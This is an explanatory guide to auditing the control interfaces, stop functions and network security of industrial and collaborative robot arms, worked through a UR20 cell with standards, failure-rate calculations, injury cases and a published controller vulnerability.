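# Auditing the control interfaces, safety systems and security systems of robots and embodied AI

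## What an audit of a robot examines

An audit of a robot examines the machine against stated criteria and documents the findings with evidence that another person could check. The machine may be a welding arm in a factory, a four-legged patrol robot, a humanoid, a vacuum cleaner or a driverless car. In each case the auditor must find out who can command it, what stops it from hurting people when something fails, and how an intruder could reach the commands or the protections.

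Records of robot-related injuries are incomplete. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mostly resulted in leg and foot fractures. The CDC, the US public health agency, noted in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* that the frequency of robot-related injuries is hard to establish because there are no standard codes for classifying them, and that injury data systems lack detail on how incidents occurred. An auditor therefore has to start from the machine and work out how it could injure someone.

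### One command, from the operator to the brakes

Suppose someone tells a factory arm to take the next part from a bin and hand it to a worker. The instruction enters through a control interface, which is any channel through which a person or program can command the robot or change its settings. The interface might be a teach pendant (a portable control station for programmers), a phone app or a cloud service that manages a fleet of robots. It might also be an AI planner, such as a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements.

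Most robots have several of these channels, so they need a rule for control authority, the right to command the robot at a given moment. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, uses the term "single point of control" in its technical manual to mean that when one source starts the motion, no other source can override it. This matters most when a programmer stands within the arm's reach. OSHA expects the programmer to control both the robot and the equipment around it, with the robot moving no faster than 250 millimetres per second, while holding a three-position enabling device. The arm moves only while the programmer keeps the device in the middle position, and stops if the programmer releases or clenches it.

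The interface passes the command to the task computer, which plans a path for the arm. Other software can change what the arm does at this stage. A safety filter may alter a planned motion that would break a limit, and an update may replace the program. One program may also call another that runs at a different speed or in a different part of the workspace. OSHA lists this as a hazard because people nearby may not expect the change.

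The safety controller sits below the task computer in the control system and runs the safety functions, which are functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as a speed limit. It does not assess whether the task is sensible. It compares speed, position or force with fixed limits, and it reads devices such as floor scanners and interlocks, which prevent hazardous motion unless a condition is met, such as a gate being closed. If a limit is exceeded or a condition is not met, it triggers a protective stop, regardless of commands from the planner or the cloud service. Anyone who can edit its settings can override it, so the settings page is also a control interface. A consumer robot may have no separate safety controller, in which case only the task software can keep a bad command from reaching the motors.

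The last components are the drives, which feed current to the motors, and the brakes, which hold the joints when the current stops. A person can intervene at this level with the emergency stop, a control triggered by hand. The robot should then enter a safe state, a condition the designer chose because it should harm no one. This state can be difficult to choose. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how developers can justify trust in robots that run learned models, points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when the robot is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hot.

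Information also travels upward from sensors, and sometimes it acts as a command. In one accident that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor sent its signal, and the robot resumed its program and struck the worker with its arm, although nobody had touched a control. An auditor who lists only buttons and apps would miss this way of starting the robot.

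### Three ways for an arm to strike a worker

A robot arm can hit a worker because of a fault, an attack or a bad decision by an AI model. Functional safety protects against faults and mistakes. For example, if the scanner that should detect the worker fails, or an engineer enters the wrong speed limit, the arm could swing into the hand-over area while the worker is reaching into it.

Security is protection against people who mean harm. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a list, compiled by the security company Trend Micro, of five classes of attack on robots. Three of them spoil products or damage the robot. The other two can injure the operator. One alters the robot's state, and the other alters the state that the operator perceives, for example by making a screen show a live arm as switched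 off.

In the third case, every component works and nobody attacks the robot, but the AI planner mistakes a sleeve for packaging or follows an instruction that doesn't mention a person standing in the way. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, observe that an instruction with no harmful language can still lead to hazardous motion, because text filters do not check whether the resulting movement is compatible with the robot's surroundings or its physical limits.

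A stuck relay, an intruder and an AI model's error can all cause the same injury to a worker, but an auditor should keep these causes separate, mainly because they call for different estimates. Gleirscher and colleagues give the usual safety formula as likelihood times severity, whereas security analysts multiply threat and access by a wider set of losses, including business impact and confidentiality. An engineer can estimate how often a relay sticks, but no comparable rate exists for an intruder, who can wait until two unlikely conditions coincide. Engineers can also measure an AI model's error rate, but the result applies only to the scenes they tested.

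Still, the separation has limits. Feng and colleagues point out that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can produce the same false reading in lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A force limit in the safety controller protects the worker in all three cases, provided that it works without the task software and the intruder cannot change it. The safety audit therefore depends partly on the security audit. Gleirscher and colleagues describe safety and security specialists working separately but meeting at fixed points to exchange findings and settle conflicts, which seems the most practical approach for a small audit team. Standards have also begun to connect safety and security. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots, added requirements for cybersecurity where it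 affects robot safety.

### Audits, certificates and who stands behind them

People use "audit" loosely for several activities that produce different results. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, defines auditing, testing and certification. Penetration testing comes from security practice, and incident investigation comes from accident prevention.

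| Activity | What it produces | Who usually performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A judgement of how far a system meets requirements fixed beforehand | The maker, a customer or an outside body |
| Test | A measured characteristic, such as stopping distance, found by a set procedure | The maker, the user or a laboratory |
| Penetration test | Evidence of whether an attacker could get in, and how far | Security specialists, on staff or hired |
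| Certification | A statement that an object has met named requirements | A body independent of the maker |
| Incident investigation | An account of how one injury or near miss happened | The employer, the maker or a public agency |

An audit's independence depends on who controls the work. A first party provides the robot, a second party has an interest in using it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A consultant whom the maker hires and directs is still doing first-party work under the ISO/IEC definitions. The maker's own statement of conformity is called a declaration, and only a third party can issue a certification. University researchers who buy a robot and search it for weaknesses are usually third parties too, although they issue no certificate and seldom see the design files. A penetration tester employed by the maker, with access to the source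 code, may well find more than an independent certifier who reads documents.

Auditors should start by reading a certificate's scope. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current text of ISO 10218-1, treats the robot as an incomplete machine. The integrator, the company that builds the arm into a working cell, then adds a gripper, a workpiece, a fence and perhaps a wall close behind the operator. A certificate for the bare arm covers none of these. The standard also excludes consumer products, medical robots, military and police robots, and service robots that the public can approach, so citing it does little to show that a home robot is safe.

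### The sequence of an audit

The auditor begins by defining the scope and the intended use. For the hand-over arm, the auditor records the robot model, the tool, the heaviest part it handles, the software and AI model versions, and foreseeable misuse. The record also covers everyone who comes near the robot, including people whose work does not involve it, such as OSHA's example of someone changing the lamp above it. OSHA also calls for separate risk assessments for cells that look identical, since one may handle a different part or stand beside a walkway.

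The auditor next lists every command path, including update channels, maintenance accounts and sensor signals that can restart motion. For each path, the auditor notes who can use it, how the robot checks their identity, what happens when the connection drops, and which source takes priority when two conflict. Many owners cannot supply such a list. *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026), an article from the industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, says companies often don't know exactly which controllers and remote access points are active in their plants.

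The auditor then lists the hazards and the safety function that protects against each. Under ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risk, the designer defines the limits of the machine, identifies its hazards, and estimates and evaluates the risk of each. The designer then reduces the risk by changing the design where possible, adding safeguards where it is not, and providing instructions and warnings for the risk that remains.

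A second method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, looks for accidents in which no part has failed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies it to a medical robot and describes its target as unsafe interactions between components that function correctly. The analyst draws the system as controllers, the processes they control and the feedback between them, and then examines each control action in four situations, which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out. For the arm they might read:

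1. Nobody provides the action, and its absence is the hazard: no stop command follows when the worker steps in.
2. Someone provides it and it causes the hazard: the gripper releases a heavy part above a hand.
3. It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order: the arm resumes before the worker has left.
4. It lasts too long or ends too soon: the arm holds still for two seconds when the worker needs five.

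The light-beam accident fits the third situation. A search for broken components would have found nothing, since the sensor, controller and arm all did what their designers intended. Gleirscher and colleagues concede that the analyst's skill limits the results of such methods.

Each hazard on the list needs a response that someone can test. A hazard with no listed response is a finding even before any testing. Gleirscher and colleagues specify such responses for a spot-welding cell in which a robot and an operator exchange parts. If both use the hand-over area at once, the robot must stop and hold still under power. If the operator approaches while the robot is bringing a part, the robot must switch to limited force. If the operator walks into the guarded area during welding, the welder must switch off and the robot must adapt its speed to its distance from the operator. Normal work then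 resumes only after the operator has left and acknowledged a notice.

The audit next examines intrusion paths, the routes by which an unauthorised person can obtain data, send commands or take control. Security analysts have their own checklists, and the IEC 62443 standards grade how strong an attacker a component should resist. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies relevant to humanoid security and found that problems repeatedly arose at the interfaces between layers, such as where a sensor reading becomes data that the planner uses. They also stress that humanoids work outside secured facilities, where strangers can walk up to them. The auditor should trace each path to the hazard list, because access to the camera feed threatens privacy, while access to the safety settings puts a worker at risk of a head injury.

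Testing with faults and misuse follows. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) sets out what a robustness test has to specify: the system, the expected behaviour, the disturbance, the procedure and the criteria for passing. "We unplugged the scanner and it seemed fine" meets perhaps one and a half of these. For tasks that an AI model plans, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes a measure that separates safe completion from mere completion:

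safe-success rate = trials completed without an unacceptable violation ÷ all trials evaluated

If the arm completes 96 of 100 hand-overs but exceeds the permitted contact force in six of those 96, its completion rate is 96% and its safe-success rate is 90%. The six are unsafe successes, which an ordinary benchmark would count towards the robot's score.

Finally, the auditor grades the findings and retests the fixes. The grade should reflect the worst injury that could result, who could cause it and from where, and whether another safeguard would still work. The retest should repeat the original test on the repaired machine and also cover other functions the fix could affect, because a patch that fixes a network vulnerability can delay a stop signal.

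### Strong and weak evidence

The strongest evidence that a robot arm will stop for a worker is a test that the auditor witnesses on the deployed version, with the same tool, payload, software and settings, in the place where the arm will work. A maker's test log for the same version is weaker evidence because someone else chose the conditions. A certificate for a different configuration is weaker still. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* explains that changing the tool or payload alters braking distance and contact pressure, so earlier results cannot be assumed to hold.

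Even a witnessed test shows only what happened that day. If a robot stops correctly thirty times in a row, its true failure rate could still be almost one in ten, at 95% confidence. For rare hardware failures, the auditor has to rely on design evidence, such as the performance level, which is a reliability grade for a single safety function. Mathematical proofs apply only to the extent that their model matches the machine. Owners most readily offer a record without accidents as evidence, but it may reflect light use or luck.

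Audit evidence also goes out of date when a robot's settings or software change. OSHA recommends monitoring the checksum of the safety settings, a short number computed from them, as a quick way to see whether anyone has altered them since the last inspection. Hannover Messe raises the harder question of how an owner validates a robot's behaviour after its AI model changes. If the maker can replace the planner overnight through the cloud, earlier test results remain reliable only for the protections that the update cannot reach.

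## Testing the stop functions of a collaborative arm

A collaborative arm is an industrial robot arm that can work within reach of people, usually because it is light and limits its own speed and force. Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer, reports in its *Safety FAQ* that it has sold more than 100,000 of them. The current robot standard avoids the term "collaborative robot". Its part on finished robot cells, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), explains that only an application can be collaborative. The same arm poses a different risk when it hands over a hot metal bolt than when it hands over a box of paper tissues. An audit of the stop functions therefore has to examine the cell as well as the arm.

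Suppose a Universal Robots UR20 arm moves parts from a bin to a bench. A fence with one interlocked gate closes off the back and sides of the cell, and a laser scanner near the floor monitors the open front. The arm slows down when someone enters the scanner's outer field and stops when they enter the inner field. A worker on the far side of the bench can still lean across and touch the gripper, because the scanner detects only legs.

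Universal Robots' *e-Series and UR-Series Safety Functions* gives 1 November 2025 as the date of the company's current functional safety document. The *Safety Functions Table* in the UR20 manual describes what each safety function does and how far the arm may overshoot each limit.

The auditor needs a written definition of the stop function before any test. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers to the standard on safety-related machine controls, lists what this definition must contain, including the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time, the operating modes, the behaviour when power fails and the conditions for restarting. For this cell, the definition might begin, "When a person enters the inner field in automatic mode, the arm brakes to a standstill within 0.5 seconds and stays stopped until someone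 outside the cell resets it."

The definition must also name the kind of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the drives immediately, category 1 brakes the arm and then cuts power, and category 2 brakes the arm and leaves the power on. On the UR20, the emergency stop is category 1. The protective stop, which Universal Robots calls a safeguard stop, is category 2. If the arm exceeds a safety limit or its safety controller detects a fault, the stop is category 0 or 1. The arm looks equally still after any of these stops, but after a category 2 stop its motors still have power and it can move again as soon as the stop signal clears. Universal Robots warns against using the emergency stop as a safeguard, because it works only if a person presses the button.

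### From one grade for everything to a grade for each function

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required a robot's safety-related control functions to meet performance level (PL) d with a category 3 circuit. "Category" here describes the circuit's architecture and is unrelated to stop categories, though people regularly confuse the two.

The 2025 edition largely abandons this blanket rule. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that Part 2 now lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot cell and assigns each a default level. The default is PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop, the enabling function and the reduced speed limit of 250 mm/s. The designer can adopt the default or justify a different level with a more comprehensive risk assessment and more paperwork. IBF Solutions calls the annex that contains the list informative,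 but ISO marks it as normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it.

The emergency stop probably has a lower default because it is a backup. The scanner has to stop the arm every time a worker walks in, perhaps hundreds of times a shift, while a person presses the emergency stop only when something else has gone wrong. Universal Robots certifies both functions at PL d, so the arm's own emergency stop exceeds the default.

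The new edition also divides robots into two classes. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), a robot is in Class I only if its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less, its tool cannot exceed 250 mm/s, and its arm cannot press with more than 50 newtons. The safety functions of a Class I robot generally need only PL b. The limits apply to what the hardware can do, so setting a low speed in software does not move a fast arm into Class I. The UR20 is in Class II, like the great majority of industrial robots, because it can move its tool faster than 250 mm/s.

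Makers of Class II robots can still comply by using PL d with a category 3 circuit. Alternatively, according to Ferraro and colleagues, they can show PL d with a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, whatever the architecture. Makers may also use safety integrity levels (SIL), where SIL 2 corresponds roughly to PL d.

An auditor has to decide which edition to apply. Universal Robots holds certificates to the 2011 edition from the testing company TÜV Rheinland and plans to be certified to the 2025 edition by January 2027. It will offer the new software as a free upgrade, but the upgrade will not make an arm sold under the old edition compliant with the new one. An audit of an installed UR20 against the 2025 edition will therefore find gaps. For example, a three-position enabling switch was optional for force-limited arms and is now mandatory. The audit report should record such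 a gap as a difference between editions, since the owner may keep using the arm under its original certificate.

### How a circuit earns its performance level

Each performance level (PL) corresponds to a range of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would prevent the safety function from working. Venus Automation's *Safety Guidelines* (2024) list the ranges. PL e, the best grade, covers values from 1E-08 to 1E-07, PL d from 1E-07 to 1E-06, PL c from 1E-06 to 3E-06, PL b from 3E-06 to 1E-05 and PL a from 1E-05 to 1E-04. The range for PL d is equivalent to one dangerous failure in one million to ten million hours.

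Engineers estimate the PFH from the architecture, the quality of the parts and the circuit's ability to detect its own faults. The measure of quality is the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) of each channel, a channel being one complete path from input to output. Keyence's *PL Parameters* gives the standard's ranges: 3 to 10 years is low, 10 to 30 is medium, and 30 to 100 is high. For a single channel that nothing monitors, the arithmetic is simple, since a year has 8,760 hours:

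PFH = 1 ÷ (MTTFD in years × 8,760)

For an unmonitored single channel, an MTTFD of 30 years gives a probability of dangerous failure of 3.8E-06 per hour, which is PL b. An MTTFD of 100 years, the most that the standard's simplified method allows for such a channel, gives 1.14E-06 per hour, which is only PL c, so better parts alone will not raise the channel to PL d.

Diagnostic coverage measures how well a circuit detects faults. It is the rate of dangerous failures the circuit detects divided by the rate of all its dangerous failures. Coverage counts as low from 60% to below 90%, medium from 90% to below 99%, and high at 99% or above.

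The architecture categories combine these ingredients. Categories B and 1 use a single channel without monitoring, and category 1 requires well-tried components. Category 2 adds regular testing to the single channel. Category 3 uses redundancy, normally two channels, so that one fault cannot disable the function. Category 4 goes further, and a build-up of undetected faults must not disable it either. Omron's *パフォーマンスレベル* ("Performance level") reproduces the results table from the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1. These are its values for channels with an MTTFD of 30 years:

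| Category | Diagnostic coverage | PFH | PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3.80E-06 | b |
| 2 | Low | 2.06E-06 | c |
| 2 | Medium | 1.21E-06 | c |
| 3 | Low | 6.94E-07 | d |
| 3 | Medium | 2.65E-07 | d |
| 4 | High | 9.54E-08 | e |

Every row assumes equally durable channels, yet the failure rate falls fortyfold from top to bottom because of redundancy and self-testing.

In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), Markus Winter, a safety product manager at the automation company, asks whether robots will now get single-channel safety circuits. Omron's table also helps to answer this question. The threshold of 4.43E-07 matches the table's value for a category 2 circuit with medium coverage and an MTTFD of 62 years, so a single channel with good parts and regular tests could qualify, but an unmonitored one could not. According to DGUV, a category 2 circuit must test itself either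 at least 100 times as often as the function is needed, or immediately on each demand and fast enough to prevent the hazard. If workers trip the scanner 200 times in an eight-hour shift, the first option requires a test about every 1.4 seconds.

A low PFH alone isn't enough to claim a performance level. If the cables for both channels run through the same duct, a forklift that crushes the duct can disable both. The failure-rate calculation also leaves out mistakes in the specification or the safety software. ISO 13849-1 has separate requirements for both problems, and an auditor should ask to see the evidence for each.

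### Adding up the scanner, relay and arm

The protective stop in this cell begins with the scanner, passes through a safety relay and ends with the arm's drives. All three have to work, so their dangerous failure rates add up. Universal Robots gives a PFH below 1.8E-07 for each of its safety functions. The values for the scanner and relay here are illustrative, and an auditor would replace them with those on the manufacturers' data sheets:

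1.8E-07 (arm) + 8E-08 (scanner) + 2E-08 (relay) = 2.8E-07 per hour

This lies within the PL d band. If 1,000 such cells ran continuously, two or three would lose the function in an average year. The result is an estimate, and ISO's *Safety of machinery*, which gives alternative formulas for PFH, notes that different methods can produce different values. Here the total could more than triple before the function dropped out of PL d, so the choice of method is unlikely to change the performance level.

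Now suppose that the integrator saves money with an ordinary single-channel relay. At best, with an MTTFD of 100 years, it contributes 1.14E-06:

1.8E-07 + 8E-08 + 1.14E-06 = 1.40E-06 per hour

The function falls to PL c, below the default for a protective stop. If the relay's MTTFD is 30 years, the total is 4.06E-06 and the function falls to PL b. The relay is probably the cheapest part in the circuit, but it accounts for about four-fifths of the risk, so a better scanner would hardly help. Even a scanner that never failed would only reduce the first total to 1.32E-06.

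Sometimes a manufacturer provides a performance level (PL) but no PFH. ISO 13849-1 has a table for combining such parts. Ferraro and colleagues apply it to a protective stop made of a robot part at PL b and a gripper part at PL c, which together reach PL b at most. An integrator who builds a demanding application around a Class I robot can easily end up with a stop function whose PL is too low for it.

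The example also shows why a performance level belongs to a function, not to a whole product. In a brochure, "PL d scanner" means the scanner is good enough to be part of a PL d function. The UR20's rating covers what happens inside the arm. With the cheap relay, the scanner stop drops to PL c even though the arm hasn't changed. The arm's speed limit stays at PL d because it doesn't depend on the relay. An auditor who finds a single grade for the whole cell in the technical file should ask which function it describes and where that function begins and ends.

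### Whether the arm stops in time

A reliable stop can still come too late. ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, gives the minimum distance between the edge of the scanner's field and the danger. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* sets out the formula in the 2024 edition:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the separation distance. K is the speed at which a person approaches, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. T is the overall system response time, from when the scanner detects someone until the hazard has ended. DDS is how far a part of the body can get past the safeguard before triggering it, and Z allows for effects such as measurement error and fading brakes.

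If the scanner, relay and arm take 0.5 seconds in total to stop the motion, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 800 mm in that time. The scanner's field must begin at least 800 mm, plus the supplements, from the nearest point the gripper or its load can reach. If a heavier part raises the response time to 0.7 seconds, the distance grows to 1,120 mm. A field that the integrator drew for the lighter part is 320 mm too short, even though the scanner, relay and brakes all work correctly.

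The supplements can be substantial because, with a scanner at floor level, a person can lean or reach forward while both feet are still outside the field. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 uses flat-rate values for this kind of approach and replaces the symbol C with DDS. ISO (2024) retired other terms too, including "minimum distance", which is now "separation distance". The auditor should write down which edition the calculation follows. ISO 10218-2:2025 still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, and under ISO's rules a dated reference means that edition only.

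The response time has to come from measurements or a documented calculation. Under ISO 13855, an engineer who measures it uses the highest of ten results. For the arm's share of the response time, Part 1 of the robot standard (ISO, 2025) includes a mandatory method for measuring stopping time and distance. Stopping performance depends heavily on speed, load and arm extension, so Epson's *Appendix C*, from another robot maker's manual, gives it at 33%, 66% and 100% of each. For this cell, the auditor should trigger the scanner while the UR20 carries its heaviest part at full speed with the arm stretched out.

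The UR20 also has a stopping-time limit, which slows the arm whenever it might otherwise take too long to stop. If the limit is set correctly, the arm should move more slowly with a heavier part and still stop within the limit. Universal Robots concludes that owners who use this function and the matching distance limit needn't check stopping performance periodically. That seems reasonable for the arm, but it doesn't cover the scanner or relay. For example, making the scanner less sensitive to dust may also slow its response. The stopping-time limit also has a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, in which a person at walking speed covers another 80 mm.

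The outer field needs its own calculation. The UR20 can take up to 500 milliseconds to switch to its reduced settings after an external signal, and a walking person covers 800 mm in that time. If the outer field extends only 500 mm beyond the inner one, the person may reach the inner field while the arm is still running at full speed. The inner distance may then be too short if the integrator calculated it for an arm that had already slowed down.

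None of these distances protects someone who runs, jumps or falls towards the robot, because ISO 13855 excludes these movements. If workers hurry past the open front of the cell, the auditor should report this as a separate hazard.

### Faults, resets and the enabling switch

Calculations are based on the circuit as drawn, so the auditor also has to test the circuit installed in the cell. A useful test is to disconnect one channel of a safety input. Each safety input on the UR20 has two channels, which should always agree. With the power off and nobody in the cell, a technician disconnects one of the two wires from the relay, restores power and tries to start the arm, which should not start. The technician then reconnects that wire and repeats the test with the other one.

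An ordinary function test cannot replace this. If somebody bridged one channel years ago to get rid of a nuisance fault, the arm would still stop whenever a person entered the field, because the other channel would still work. Everyone would believe the circuit was sound, but a single further fault could disable the stop.

The auditor should check the reset next. Universal Robots lets the integrator choose whether the arm resumes automatically when the scanner's field clears or waits for a manual reset. Automatic resumption is safe only if nobody can stand undetected between the field and the arm. The auditor should walk the floor of the cell with the arm locked out and look for places where someone could, such as behind the bin. If there are any, the cell needs a manual reset button placed where nobody inside can reach it and the person pressing it can see the whole area.

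The reset button also needs a test against misuse. DGUV explains that a manual reset must respond to a change in the signal, so that a button somebody has taped down doesn't count as a permanent reset. The UR20's reset input responds when its signal changes from low to high. To test the whole chain, the auditor holds the button down while someone else triggers the scanner with a test object and then removes the object. The arm should stay stopped. After a proper reset, it should wait for a separate start command.

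The auditor tests the enabling switch by releasing it while the arm moves slowly in manual mode, then repeats the test by squeezing it hard, since a frightened person may do either. Both should cause a category 2 stop. The programmer can use an on-screen slider to raise the speed above the initial limit of 250 mm/s, but the limit should return to 250 mm/s the next time the programmer activates the switch.

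If the integrator has not connected an external mode switch to the UR20, the touchscreen determines the mode. The enabling switch has no effect in automatic mode, so a programmer standing beside the arm could be relying on a switch that doesn't work. Universal Robots recommends an external mode switch and offers password protection for mode changes, and the auditor should check whether the owner uses them.

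### Gates that people bypass

An interlocked gate protects people only if they can't get in another way. HSE Network (2026) reported that a worker at Pelagia Shetland suffered catastrophic injuries at a machine whose gate people could bypass. The company has since reinstated the perimeter fence. An auditor should walk around the whole cell and look for missing panels, gaps beneath the fence and boxes that someone could use as steps. Signs of tampering with the interlock include a spare actuator left in the switch, a magnet taped over a sensor and a stray jumper wire in the cabinet. The auditor should also open each gate while the arm is running and check that the arm stops.

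People who work inside a robot cell need lockout as well as gates and scanners. They disconnect the machine from its energy supply and lock the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. In June 2016, a machine operator and three co-workers at Ajin USA, an auto parts manufacturer, entered a robotic cell to clear a sensor fault. A robot restarted abruptly and fatally crushed one of them, Regina Elsea. OSHA cited the company for 51 safety violations, 48 of them willful, and an administrative law judge upheld most of the violations in February 2023.

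According to the US Department of Justice, several people were in the cell when the robot struck Elsea, and none had followed the lockout procedure. In a statement quoted by the Star-Telegram, the department said that in the 15 minutes before, workers had entered cells without lockout at least five times in front of their supervisors, who did nothing to stop them. On two other occasions, supervisors went in without lockout themselves. Ajin pleaded guilty to a willful violation of the lockout standard. The court fined it $500,000, the legal maximum, and ordered $1 million in restitution and three years of probation under a safety plan that a third-party auditor oversees.

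The company had lockout procedures, but Valley Times-News' *Ajin USA sentenced, ordered to pay $1.5 million in accidental death suit* reported that supervisors had failed to enforce them effectively for at least two years. An auditor who only read the documents could have passed the company on lockout. Watching workers clear a few faults would probably have exposed the problem within 15 minutes.

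In the UR20 cell, the auditor should therefore watch how workers deal with a real jam and compare the number of people inside with the number of locks on the switch. The auditor should also time the official procedure. If a thirty-second repair requires ten minutes of lockout, and the production target allows for neither, workers will look for a way round the lockout. According to DGUV, ISO 13849-1 now requires designers to minimise the motive for defeating a safety function, so a procedure that gives workers such a motive may be a design finding as well as a disciplinary matter. Moving a sensor so that workers can clean it from outside the fence might remove their reason to go in.

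### Contact force at the bench

A worker who leans across the bench can touch the gripper without triggering the scanner, so the arm has to limit the force of any contact. ISO 10218-2 distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the arm traps a hand against something and keeps pressing, from transient contact, in which the arm strikes a person who can move away. A collision has to stay within the standard's limits for both force and pressure.

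Ferraro and colleagues cite research at the University of Mainz on how hard a machine can press on a person before it hurts. A force of 50 newtons and a pressure of 100 N/cm², which is that force spread over half a square centimetre, were both below the pain threshold for every part of the body in the study. The standard uses these conservative figures for Class I robots. A UR20 may press harder, provided measurements show that contact stays within the limits for the part of the body it could hit.

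The arm's force limit does not by itself limit the pressure on the skin, which also depends on the shape of whatever touches it. At 100 newtons, a flat 2 cm² pad presses with 50 N/cm², while a 0.25 cm² corner of a metal part presses with 400 N/cm². The UR20's force limit also has a tolerance of 25 newtons, so a setting of 100 newtons could allow 125.

The auditor should place a gauge that records force and pressure wherever the arm could trap a hand, and run the real program with the real gripper and part. The worst places are often where the arm moves down towards the bench. For transient contact, Universal Robots recommends the momentum limit, which the auditor should test with the heaviest load. The integrator can disable the arm's separate limit on clamping at the wrist joints.

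After a force-limit stop, the UR20 normally backs off a little, which would release a trapped hand. But the standard controller performs this movement, and Universal Robots says it is not part of the safety function. The auditor should therefore assume that the arm may stay where it stopped, with somebody's fingers under it, and check that a colleague knows how to free the trapped person and can do so quickly.

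### Comparing the live settings with the record

ISO includes safety settings among the things to verify and validate in a finished cell, and the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 added more detailed requirements for documenting how people set them. The auditor can't use the checksum that OSHA recommends to work out which setting changed or whether the change matters.

For the UR20, this means comparing the speed, force, momentum and stopping limits, the safety planes that bound the arm's workspace, and the weight and centre of gravity of the load. Many of the limits have a normal and a reduced version, and the auditor should check both. The scanner's fields are stored in the scanner, so the arm's checksum won't change if someone shortens them to stop nuisance trips.

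The calculations in the file also need checking. Universal Robots (2018) gave a PFH of 1.20E-07 for the stopping-distance limit on its e-Series arms, but the current maximum for each function is 1.8E-07. The company says it updated the values to allow more design flexibility in its supply chain. With the illustrative scanner and relay, the total would be 2.2E-07 using the old value and 2.8E-07 using the new one. Both totals meet PL d, but a circuit closer to the limit could lose its PL d rating even though the installed equipment hasn't changed.

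Finally, the auditor should record the software version. Universal Robots has warned owners that on versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, an external connection could make the robot move if someone had manually opened its network ports. It tells them to install version 5.25.1 or later.

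## Attacks on the same arm over a factory network

Version 5.25.1 of the UR20's software also fixed a flaw that let intruders take over the arm's task computer. Universal Robots' advisory, *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), is named after the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The flaw was in the Dashboard Server, an optional service in PolyScope 5, the software used to program and run the arm. The service required no password and passed some of the text it received to the operating system without first making it safe. Anyone who could reach the service over the network could therefore run their own code on the controller.

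The Dashboard Server gives a connected machine extensive control over the arm even when it works as intended. According to Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series*, the machine can power the arm, release its brakes, load and start programs, and switch between manual and automatic mode. It can also release the arm after a fault such as a collision has stopped it. Universal Robots tells users to inspect the cause first, but someone in another building may not be able to see the cell.

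### What the severity score leaves out

The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 under version 3.1 of CVSS, the usual scheme for scoring vulnerabilities, and 9.3 under version 4.0. The 9.8 is the sum of 3.89 points for ease of attack and 5.87 for damage to data and software, rounded up. An equivalent flaw in an office printer would get the same score, because the version 3.1 formula has no term for injury. *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, links to a version 4.0 rating that records no effects beyond the controller, even though this controller moves an arm. An auditor has to regrade the flaw using the robot cell's own list of hazards.

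An attack is possible only if the Dashboard Server is enabled and the intruder can reach its port. Universal Robots says its arms "are not designed to be accessible directly from the Internet" and that company firewalls typically block such access. If a firewall admits only devices on the cell's own network, the CVSS version 3.1 severity score is 8.8, which is still high. CISA knew of no public exploitation when it published its advisory on 14 May 2026.

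Vera Mens, a researcher at the industrial security company Claroty, found the flaw. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, she agrees that these networks are generally not exposed to the public. But she adds that they are often flat, meaning any device on them can reach any other, so an intruder may not find it hard to gain a foothold. She warns that the damage could spread from one arm to a fleet and the equipment connected to it.

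Recent cases support her point about footholds. *Attackers Exploit Critical Siemens IoT2050 Flaw to Plant Remote Command Backdoors* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported attacks on a Siemens device that links factory equipment to other networks. *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported a flaw that affects 26 products, only 13 of which had fixes. On a flat network, an intruder could use either kind of device to reach the arm. The auditor therefore needs a list of the other devices on the arm's network as well as the arm's own software version.

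### Checking that the fix is in place

An auditor can check for this vulnerability by reading the arm's version number, but the first public record listed the wrong safe version. NIST's *CVE-2026-8153 Detail* (2026), the US vulnerability database entry of 8 May, gave 5.21.1 as the first safe version. GCVE's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), another database's copy of the record, includes an update of 11 May that corrects this to 5.25.1. An auditor using the first record would have passed an arm running 5.24, which was still vulnerable.

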